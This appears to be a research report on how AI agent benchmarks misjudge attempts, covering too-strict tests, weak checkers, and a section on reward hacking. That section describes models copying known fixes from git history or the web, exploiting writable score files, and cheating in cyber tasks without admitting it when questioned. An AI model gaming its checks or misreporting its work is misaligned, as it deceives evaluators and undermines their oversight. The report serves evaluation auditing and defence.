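A generated test can enforce a detail that the issue never mentions, a fault that OpenAI also found in tests written by people. For example, pytest, a testing tool, crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The human-written fix displays the data safely and happens to shorten it to 42 characters. One test generated for *SWE-ABS* required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, so it would reject a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more characters.

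Yu, Cao and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks when they inspected the results by hand, although their method includes automatic steps meant to remove them. They corrected the tests before calculating the figures above. They also report that when those 53 tasks are left out, the new tests reject 1,683 patches (15.2%) and scores fall by an average of 11.2 points.

Some of the remaining rejections are disputable. The main example in *SWE-ABS* is a Django issue that asked for the database password to be passed in an environment variable, a setting that one program gives another. These variables must be text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches do not, and they fail when the new test supplies a number as the password. The failure is real, and a careful programmer might have prevented it, but nothing in the issue covers passwords that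 are not text. By the standard Wang and colleagues applied, the case could well have counted as undecided.

In PROBE, Li and colleagues also rewrite the human fix without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another, and discard any test that fails on the rewritten code. A language model then screens out tests that seem tied to the human fix. Together, these steps removed 23% of the candidate tests. The rewriting catches tests that depend on how the code is written, but only the language model could catch the test in the pytest example, because every rewritten version of the fix still shortens the output to 42 characters.

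Li and colleagues also reviewed 66 of the rejected patches by hand and concluded that all were invalid, though they mention one ambiguous rejection elsewhere in the paper. In PatchDiff, by contrast, 51 of 77 cases were undecided. The tests probably explain part of the difference, since PROBE's generator has to check whether a difference violates the issue, while PatchDiff's looks for any difference. The reviewers' standards may also have differed. Wang and colleagues had a separate "uncertain" category, whereas Li and colleagues asked whether each rejection reflected an incomplete solution or a test fitted too closely to the human fix.

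A better check would use several correct solutions to the same issue, written in different ways. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides a benchmark in which generated tests must accept a pool of correct patches and reject a pool of incorrect ones. Checkers for tasks other than bug fixing can also be too strict. In *Veritas* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues had language models write checkers for several kinds of agent task without seeing a reference solution, and the checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

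### KernelBench's random inputs

In KernelBench, the agent writes a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, to replace a slower piece of code. The checker runs both programs on random inputs and accepts the kernel if the outputs are close enough. The original code supplies the right answer for any input, so the checker isn't limited to a few handwritten examples, but its result still depends on which inputs it tries.

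Zhu and colleagues found that the checker varied the values in each input *tensor* (an array of numbers) but never its shape or memory layout. Shape matters because a graphics processor divides an array into blocks. If a block holds 256 numbers, an array of 1,024 fills four blocks exactly, while an array of 1,000 leaves the last one partly empty. A kernel that mishandles partly empty blocks still passes if the checker tries only the array of 1,024. Zhu and colleagues had a model write more varied tests, verified them by hand, and concluded that KernelBench overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

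For some tasks, even the random values test almost nothing. One task includes the function relu(*x* − 2), which returns *x* − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. KernelBench draws *x* from between 0 and 1, so the right answer is always 0, and a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0 passes. Drawing more random numbers from the same range would not catch this kernel.

The problem extends beyond KernelBench. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) covers five benchmarks and systems for generating kernels, none of which varies the shape or number format of the inputs when scoring correctness. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) recommends testing sizes that tend to break kernels, such as 1, primes, and numbers just above or below a power of two.

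In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested the official check by inserting small faults into correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. They kept the 7,384 faulty versions for which they found a valid input that exposed the fault. The official check missed 16.9% of these. It caught most arithmetic mistakes, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but missed 78.6% of the faults in numerical precision. These percentages are shares of inserted faults, so they do not measure how often agents' kernels are wrong.

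The checker misses many precision faults because it allows an error of 0.01, however small the correct answer is. One problem applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros is well within the allowed error and passes.

Harsher inputs can make tests reject correct kernels. Two correct kernels may add the same numbers in different orders and therefore round differently, and with very large positive and negative values the difference can exceed the allowed error. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method, whose code was not available, for generating harsher inputs. Their reconstruction rejected correct kernels 107 times. Their own method discards any input on which a correct kernel fails. With two inputs per problem, chosen for the faults they expose, it detected 98.0%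 of the inserted faults and 94.8% of faults that were not used to choose the inputs.

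## Attempts of known correctness fed to the checker

Auditors can also test a checker by giving it an attempt they already know to be right or wrong. The mutants in the previous section are examples from coding tasks, and auditors have also used the method on customer service, command-line and simulated robot tasks. The method doesn't need an agent, so a benchmark's makers can use it before release. It can also reveal false fails if the auditor builds correct attempts that differ from the reference solution.

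### Doing nothing and listing every answer

The simplest wrong attempt is to do nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran τ-bench with an agent that stopped immediately, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The tasks it passed were the impossible requests described earlier, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket, for which the checker expects an unchanged database and no particular text in the reply.

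An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. It must have failed some tasks that the empty agent passes, presumably by changing something it should have left alone, so these tasks do detect agents that give in to the customer. Zhu and colleagues describe the empty agent's result as an overestimate of 38%. That is correct for that agent, whose true score is 0, but an agent that checks the booking and refuses the request deserves to pass.

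τ-bench also reports a measure of consistency, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* attempts. A real agent's score on this measure usually falls as *k* grows, while the empty agent stays at 38% for any *k*.

A second trivial agent replied with all the data in the database. This reply contains the required text in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, where that text is a trivial string such as "4" or comes straight from the database. Including the tasks that an empty attempt passes, this agent scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks.

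Zhu and colleagues found similar faults in WebArena. An agent can satisfy its looser string rule by copying out whatever the website contains. The LLM judge accepted an empty reply for tasks that have no answer. It also made an arithmetic mistake on a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes, but the judge passed an agent that answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high. In one place they attribute the upper figure to string matching, but their fuller account also includes the judge's errors.

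A checker can also give a high score to a well-formatted report of work the agent never did. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring program of their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable data service and submits a clean set. An empty file scored 0.648 out of 1 when it came with well-formed metadata and an orderly log. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. The "correctness" part of the score compared the number of submitted records with the number the agent had declared, and no part compared the records with the true data. Correct records scored 0.398 lower when the agent's description contradicted them.

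Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted faults in τ-bench's checker and in a checker for an invented domain. The test suite included an empty attempt, a talk-only attempt that states the required answers without making the required changes, the reference solution, and a correct answer in an alternative spelling. It also tested whether scoring disturbs the database. The suite caught 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and task domain in which the fault demonstrably changed the checker's behaviour. Without the empty and talk-only attempts, it missed some versions of three of the seven kinds of fault, including one that made the checker ignore the database. Nothing in the suite caught a rule that was too lenient about numbers. Chen designed all the planted faults, so the detection rate may not hold for faults that arise by accident.

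### Near-misses and harmless variants

An empty attempt can't show whether a checker notices a small mistake. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues needed official verdicts they could trust, because they used them to grade checkers written by language models. Where a benchmark stores its reference solution as a series of actions or a patch, they build four kinds of attempt from it:

- The reference solution itself must pass.
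- A *no-op*, which changes nothing, must fail.
- A *near-miss* is the reference solution with one step removed or one value moved to a neighbouring one. It must fail.
- A *harmless variant* is the reference solution with an irrelevant addition, such as an extra lookup. It must pass.

Suppose the reference solution moves a booking from Friday to Saturday and adds two bags. One near-miss leaves out the bags and another adds three. A harmless variant looks up the booking twice. A checker that compares the whole database will reject both near-misses, while one that compares only the date will accept them. When the checker's verdict differed from the intended one, the team decided by hand whether the attempt or the checker was wrong.

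The team tested 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 89 of them, every verdict was correct. On 33, the checker rejected the no-op and an average of 53% of each task's near-misses, but accepted at least one near-miss. In the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so the no-op passes the database comparison. In 23 of these, the checker also requires no text in the agent's messages, so the no-op gets full marks. The weakness Zhu and colleagues found in τ-bench was still present in its successor.

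The checker did not reject any harmless variant. This is only weak evidence that it never fails a correct attempt, because an extra lookup leaves the final database exactly as the reference solution does. The test would not reveal a checker that rejects different outcomes that are as good as the expected one or better, such as the better solution Claude Opus 4.5 found to a flight booking task.

SWE-bench Verified did much better. On 138 of 140 tasks, the tests accepted the human fix and rejected both an empty patch and, where the team could build one, the fix with one of its added lines deleted. The other two tasks gave unstable verdicts. Li and colleagues tried many small changes per task, such as a slightly different comparison, and in 77% of the benchmark's tasks they found a mutant that passed every original test. Deleting a line often breaks the fix outright, so rejecting those patches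 doesn't show that the tests catch other kinds of mistake.

The checks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, are handwritten to accept any code that provides the requested function. Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed one *hunk* (a block of neighbouring changes) at a time from the reference solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one shortened solution still received full marks. Removing single lines instead raised the count to 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so the team reports only the figure for hunks. They treat every solution missing a hunk as incomplete, but some hunks may be unnecessary, in which case 36 is somewhat too high.

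MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use tools, instead uses one LLM judge to compare the answers to all 500 tasks with lists of factual claims. The team submitted the same answer to each task twice, at the setting that should make the judge's output most repeatable, and the verdict changed on 72 tasks. The judge also rejected 47 correct paraphrases of the reference answer. Even when the answer repeated the reference claims word for word, the judge marked all of them as fulfilled on only 475 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, yet it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

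The judge changes its verdict on 14% of repeated answers, so it will reject some paraphrases by chance. There may therefore be fewer than 47 tasks on which it consistently rejects correct paraphrases. Scoring each paraphrase several times would show how many rejections come from strictness and how many from instability.

### Damaged attempts that are still correct

Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its scientific counterpart, TB-Science, store the reference solution as a script, and their tests examine what the script leaves behind. *Veritas* cut the script short, or let it finish and then damaged one of its output files, for example by raising the first number by 10%, deleting a record or emptying the file. It could test only 33 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench and 39 of 70 in TB-Science, mostly because the reference solutions to the other tasks did not earn full marks on the systems it used. The tests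 rejected the no-op on all 72 tasks.

The tests accepted 44 of 133 damaged attempts in Terminal-Bench and 46 of 146 in TB-Science. The team found that 34 and 41 of these, respectively, still met every requirement of the task. In some, the cut had removed only a command that printed a message. That left 10 false passes on 6 Terminal-Bench tasks and 5 on 3 TB-Science tasks, or 8% and 3% of the damaged attempts. Assuming that every damaged attempt was wrong would have put the error rate at about a third in each benchmark, at least four times too high.

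The real number of defects may still be higher than these counts, because the team applied the same few kinds of damage to every task without reading the tests to see what the tests didn't check.

### Simulated robots

Auditors who have read a checker can design attempts to test a suspected gap in it. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for benchmarks in which a model controls a simulated robot. A handwritten checker uses object positions and other data from the simulator to decide whether the robot has, for example, put a cup on a coaster.

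Designers often validate these checkers with a scripted expert, a program that performs the task in one reliable way. Like any reference solution, the expert shows only that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task. The benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, for example, keeps a starting arrangement only if the expert passes. One of its tasks is to shake a bottle, but the checker reports success as soon as the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm off the table. The expert doesn't expose this fault because it does shake the bottle. Another task is to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the checker also requires both to be at the centre of the table. The expert takes them there, so it doesn't expose the extra condition either.

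The team's auditing system, SimAudit, uses a language model to look for other cases. The model reads the instruction and the checker's code, then describes separately what the instruction requires and what the code accepts. It uses the differences to propose up to four situations in which the checker would be wrong. It then writes a short program to create each situation in the unmodified simulator and records the checker's verdict. A separate model looks at images of the scene, without seeing the code, and judges whether the robot has done the task.

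In one RoboTwin task, the robot must place a computer mouse on a stand. The checker requires the mouse to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the latest command to each gripper to be "open". It doesn't check the mouse's height or whether the mouse touches the stand. SimAudit's program had the robot grasp the mouse, carry it over the stand and lift it, then sent the command to open the gripper. On the next simulation step, the checker reported success and the episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

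Across 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the model proposed 568 situations, and in 183 the checker gave the predicted verdict. The image review rejected about two-thirds of those 183. In some, the robot had reasonably completed the task, and others required the program to move an object to an impossible position. After duplicates were removed, 61 defects remained on 49 tasks, of which 40 were false passes and 21 were false fails. Two people independently confirmed all 61, and a check of 50 rejected cases found no real defects. Only about one in nine of the model's proposals led to a distinct, confirmed defect, so a suspicion based on reading code needs testing before it counts as a finding.

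The table groups the 61 defects by main cause.

| What the checker does | Example | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a condition | Lifting a bottle counts as shaking it | 17 | 0 |
| Adds a condition | Both bottles must be at the centre of the table | 0 | 15 |
| Reads an indirect signal | A command to open the gripper counts as letting go | 10 | 6 |
| Allows too much room | A straw lying across a cup's rim counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
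| Decides too early | A stack of blocks passes while it is falling over | 3 | 0 |

The same indirect signal can cause both kinds of error. RoboTwin counts a gripper as open only if its last command was above 0.8. So a robot that sets a cup on its coaster and moves away fails if the last gripper command was 0.7.

The direction of error also differs between benchmarks. In RoboCasa365, 17 of 18 defects are false passes, and many of them come from shared code that tests only contact and horizontal distance. In RoboDojo, 9 of 12 defects are false fails. One RoboDojo checker rejects a figure 8 that the robot has placed upside down, although an 8 looks the same either way up.

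In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the checker recorded a success while the object was still in the gripper. When Song and colleagues let these simulations continue, the object ended up in the right place in all ten. They still count these cases as false passes because they judge the scene at the moment of the verdict, and a robot that stopped there would get the same credit. Someone who cares only about the object's final position might exclude them, which would reduce the total to 51.

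### How often real agents meet the defects

A built attempt can prove that a checker has a defect, but it can't show how often the defect changes an agent's score. In the formula from the first section, *a* is the share of an agent's bad attempts that the checker accepts. It depends on how often the agent makes each kind of mistake, which only real episodes can show. Suppose a checker rejects every empty attempt and accepts half of all near-misses. If 10% of a weak agent's failures are near-misses and the rest are empty, *a* is 5%. If 60% of a stronger agent's failures are near-misses and the rest are empty, *a* is 30%.

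*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is one of two benchmarks with data on both the gaps in its checkers and their effect on verdicts. Its agents add rules to video games, such as how high a step a character can climb. The team created 666 mutants, which are solutions with one required capability removed, and ran them through the original checkers for 36 tasks. The checkers passed 127 mutants, which revealed 24 missing checks across 19 of the 36 tasks. The team added these checks and rescored the work of nine models, each run in two agent frameworks. Only three verdicts changed, fewer than 1% of the 648 there would be if every model attempted every task in both frameworks.

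*NFTBench* (2026) tests agents that handle NFTs, digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. A grader that checked only the final state caught 6 of 285 constructed cases in which assets left an account unintentionally. It also missed every case in which the agent briefly gave someone else permission to move tokens, since the permission was gone by the end. Of 3,195 recorded episodes, it accepted 63 (2%) that a grader that checked the full trajectory rejected. Forty-three of those 63 contained forbidden permissions.

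Built attempts can also make a checker look better than it is. Che and colleagues tried a weaker version of their checker that used only the one game scenario agents can see while they work. It accepted 76% of the mutants, but 86% of the real solutions that the full checker had failed, probably because agents had already tested their work on that scenario and their remaining mistakes showed up only in others. Another version, which used all the scenarios but checked only the final state of each game, accepted 35% of the mutants and 13% of the failed real solutions. The acceptance rate for built attempts can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for real ones.

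For the robot benchmarks, repairing the defects changed the verdict on at most 9.1% of any model's episodes. Such figures apply only to the models tested.

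## Checkers that an agent can influence

Even a thorough set of tests can produce a false pass if the agent can change the tests, their results or the file that holds the score. An agent that can read the stored answer can pass without changing any of these. Researchers call both methods *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

Tampering and copying undermine a score in different ways. If an agent forges the test results, it gets a false pass because the task remains undone. If it copies the human fix, the program works, so outcome validity holds, but task validity fails because the pass is poor evidence that the agent could have written the fix itself.

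SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs, kept its test files where the agent could overwrite them. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could therefore score 100% without completing any job. They also report that KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where a kernel could read them instead of computing them.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

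*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of reward hacking and sorts their causes into eight classes.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the checker share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in the same container |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public code repository includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
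| The checker runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench does this with some database answers |
| The agent's answer can give instructions to an LLM judge | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking it off |
| Text matching is too loose | A WebArena answer that lists many common values can pass |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench does not count a crash during scoring as a failure |
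| The checker trusts output that the agent could have produced | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| The agent has permissions it does not need | AgentBench gives a container control over the machine that hosts it |

An agent can exploit loose matching and gaps in the scoring logic without tampering, as it can the weak tests described earlier. The other classes of weakness concern what the agent can reach or control.

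The team then built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages. In the first, *reconnaissance*, the agent reads the benchmark's code to find out how it runs and scores attempts, and where material from the tested agent enters the checker. In the second, the *flaw scan*, it looks for each of the eight classes of flaw and records which tasks each flaw affects. In the third, *exploit construction*, it writes a program designed to score as high as possible without doing the tasks. This program must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

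BenchJack's exploits scored close to 100% on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. On AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks, the exploit worked on all the database tasks but scored below 90% overall. BenchJack also listed 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either one task or a whole benchmark, and a few benchmark-wide flaws were enough to produce the near-perfect scores. The scores demonstrate that the exploits work, but the count of 219 is less certain because it relies on a coding agent's reading of the code.

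The most damaging fault was trusting output produced where the agent can write. SWE-bench applies the agent's patch, runs the tests in the same container and works out from the printed output which tests passed. It first restores the test files from the human fix, so an agent gains nothing by editing those. But it doesn't remove other files the agent has added, and these can change the results that the test program reports. A forged pass looks the same as a real one in the output, so the checker accepts it however good the tests are. In the Agent-Eval Checklist, which they published with BenchJack, Wang, Li and colleagues therefore ask designers to run grading code outside the agent's container.

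BenchJack studies the checker's code before it plans the exploit, an advantage that an ordinary agent lacks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found 16% of 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks exploitable from the task description alone. The benchmarks differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with BenchJack's near-perfect scores, but those scores don't mean that an agent would find the same exploits during a test. One version of the WebArena exploit also used a stand-in model that answered as both the agent and the judge, which an agent could not normally arrange.

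### Repairs that stopped one exploit but not the next

Wang, Li and colleagues showed a coding agent each benchmark's exploit and list of flaws, then had it repair the benchmark. The original exploits then failed on almost every task, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the repaired benchmarks. Only the repairs to AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

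The team repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four more secure benchmarks. Within three rounds, the exploitable share fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two. BenchJack found no further exploits on WebArena and OSWorld, but some may still exist. The team concluded that benchmarks where the agent and the checker share an environment need a redesign, because each repair leaves the agent able to write somewhere the checker relies on.

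Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, ran into a similar problem when they tried to hide answers. The program git stores a repository's history of changes, and in some SWE-bench Pro tasks that history included the future fix. They blocked this route in one task and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, the agent still read the hidden test from a copy elsewhere in the container. After they removed that copy too, no agent in the next runs reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

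Closing every route can also make a task much harder. In one task from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the agent has to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models had passed by downloading the description, each from a different place. Luo and colleagues blocked the network and gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine succeeded.

### Published scores that included retrieved answers

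In January 2026 the Chinese lab IQuestLab reported that its model IQuest-Coder-V1 had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to a discussion on Hacker News, outsiders who read the lab's published trajectories found the model looking up future fixes in the git history. SWE-bench had already corrected this fault, but the lab was using old containers. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that the lab reran the evaluation and lowered the score to 76.2%.

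Wang, Li and colleagues say that about a quarter of the model's original passes came from copied fixes. That would be about 100 of its 407 passes, yet the corrected score is only 26 tasks lower. If both figures are right, the model could solve most of the tasks where it copied a fix without the history, so the number of copied fixes overstates how much copying raised the score.

The same pattern appears in a larger experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model read the trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. In 63% of the successful trajectories, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. The agent scored 87.1%, but it would have scored about 32% if it could not have solved any of those tasks without the known fix. When Cursor removed the git history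 and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%. The restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate help, so losing access to known fixes may not explain the entire 14-point drop.

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. Such differences can reverse a ranking. On the related SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the open environment (79.2% to 76.3%) but lower in the restricted one (71.6% to 76.1%). NIST, the US standards agency, says more generally that loopholes penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

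Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. They counted a trajectory as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used an illegitimate route that affected its grade. The table gives the share of the compared SWE-bench Pro tasks on which at least one passing attempt was a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
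| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The newest models' lower violation rates are not simply a result of passing fewer tasks, because Fable 5 had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the network or the git history, so the newer models may have behaved better or may have had fewer chances to commit violations. Rates were also much lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the highest rate they report is 12.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

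In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, also found successful cases in its older evaluation records. In three runs, GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge from the Cybench benchmark by finding the answer online, and o3 did the same in one run. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed 2 of 498 tasks after reading newer versions of the code. Five models also passed tasks in CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench without exploiting the intended weakness. In one of these tasks, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a specific software flaw but instead sent it endless data until it stopped responding.

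METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* depended largely on how it treated cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

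Sometimes the people submitting an agent were responsible, rather than the agent itself. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed the agent OB-1 from their leaderboard because its program contained encrypted solutions. They removed another, Pilot, because its setup uploaded the test files, which its developer called an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions during several runs, and the maintainers changed the scores for those runs to 0.

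### Whether a vulnerable checker means a wrong score

A loophole does not prove that any published score is wrong, and neither do the defects that auditors found with attempts they built themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes that hacking alone can almost fully solve some major benchmarks, but that researchers still have limited ways to measure how often models do it. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. For example, several models tried to edit the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this never worked because the benchmark restores those files. Most of the inflated coding scores described above came from finding answers, not from forging test results as BenchJack did.

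The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, offers some support for this objection. It says that all four agentic benchmarks Poolside used were open to hacking, but that a judge model and manual review found no significant hacking in its runs. However, Poolside had already removed the leaked git history, so the result doesn't show what its models would have done with it. Poolside also had to inspect the runs before it could say they were clean.

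A score doesn't show how the agent earned it. Outsiders could challenge IQuest-Coder-V1's 81.4% because they had the trajectories, and NIST recommends that evaluators share theirs. A clean record for one model also doesn't mean the next will be clean, as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 shows. Some evaluators block known shortcuts in advance. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes any git history dated after each bug report. This makes copying much less likely, but the repair experiments show why someone should still check the passes. Terminal-Bench now requires a trajectory for every passing attempt and has a model examine them all.

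Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating tried it in some cybersecurity tasks. When questioned afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done. The rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates count attempts rather than passes, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that successful cheating does not inflate its published results.

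Whoever reads the trajectories also needs a rule for what counts as cheating. Programmers may look things up online, so a network connection alone is weak evidence of cheating. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a rule from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which instructs a judge model to consider the material the agent obtained rather than the sites it visited. An agent may consult a library's manual and write its own code, but it fails if it downloads the benchmark's solution.

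## Second judgments on recorded episodes

Researchers find out how often a checker misjudges real agents by having people or models judge recorded episodes again and comparing their judgments with the checker's. This works only if the records show what the agent did and the sample includes both episodes the checker passed and episodes it failed. The second judges also make mistakes, so researchers need to measure their error rate too.

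### Recorded failures on web and desktop tasks

Dong and colleagues audited 150 public episodes that a checker had scored as failures. They took 93 from web benchmarks and 57 from agent runs on OSWorld-Verified, a revised release of OSWorld. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read each trajectory independently and chose one of four labels: the agent really failed, the agent did the task but the checker rejected it, the task was broken, or the record was unclear. For real failures, the models also named the cause.

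Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the episodes without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 episodes on which the models had disagreed, mostly about the cause of a failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. If the two groups agreed on a label, it became final; otherwise, a majority vote decided the label. The other 46 episodes kept the label that both models had given.

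By these labels, 23 of the 150 fail verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were false fails (10.7% of the 150), and the other 7 (4.7%) came from broken tasks that no agent could have passed.

Three benchmarks in the table have not appeared earlier in this report. VisualWebArena has web tasks that depend on images, AssistantBench has questions that the agent must research on the open web, and WorkArena covers office work in the business software ServiceNow.

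| Benchmark | Fails reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Broken task: the machine had no battery data to report |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | False fail: the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | None given |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Broken task: one search engine returned an error and another demanded a CAPTCHA |
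| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Correct fail: the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed "No Results" |

The differences fit the way each checker works. WorkArena's checker looks up particular records and fields in ServiceNow, where wording hardly matters, while WebArena's often compares text. But the samples are small. If 10% of WorkArena's fail verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still include no wrong verdicts about one time in twelve.

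Dong and colleagues also had the two models judge the episodes without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts, and the number of false fails it detected fell from 14 to 8. Claude changed 13 verdicts, and its number fell from 10 to 6. Without the images, a judge must rely largely on the agent's description of what happened, so a benchmark's errors are harder to find if it publishes only text.

The result also depends on who judges. On the 104 episodes that all four judged, Claude considered 7.7% of the fail verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each considered 13.5% wrong, and the other human group 20.2%. These episodes were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models. Even so, the spread between judges is about as wide as the 95% interval, which covers only sampling uncertainty.

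### Expert labels for both passes and fails

Dong and colleagues sampled no recorded successes, so their audit can't detect false passes. Their web episodes came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection in which experts had labelled passes as well as fails. It contains 1,302 episodes by agents based on four models. The tasks came from the four web benchmarks in the table and from WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena. Six researchers who work on web agents used the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. A second annotator relabelled one agent's WebArena episodes and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

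Lù and colleagues used the expert labels to measure the *precision* and *recall* of the benchmarks' rule-based checkers and of 12 LLM judges. Precision is the share of passes that are correct, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the checker passes. The experts judged 295 of the 1,106 episodes reserved for testing to be successes. The table shows the rule-based checkers and three of the judges, with error counts calculated from the published percentages.

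| Checker | Precision | Recall | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 32 | 130 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 106 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 147 | 30 |
| NNetNav judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 220 | 52 |

The rules rejected 44% of successful attempts. For example, one WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the checker accepted only the park's name.

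The LLM judges more often made the opposite mistake of accepting failed episodes as successes, and none of the 12 reached 70% precision. In one episode, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent opened the wrong product and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

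The 44% does not contradict the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found, because the two figures have different denominators. The rules' 130 false fails are 44% of the 295 successful attempts but 14% of the 909 fail verdicts. The two studies found similar rates on individual benchmarks. The expert labels imply that 24% of WebArena's fail verdicts and 15% of VisualWebArena's were false, compared with 22% and 13% in the later audit. The episodes come from the same collection, but different people and models labelled them, so the agreement makes the estimates more credible.

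The shared source also limits what we can learn about AssistantBench from the later audit. Lù and colleagues had switched the benchmark's agents to DuckDuckGo because the default search engine blocked automated browsers. Some of the broken tasks may therefore reflect how these runs were set up.

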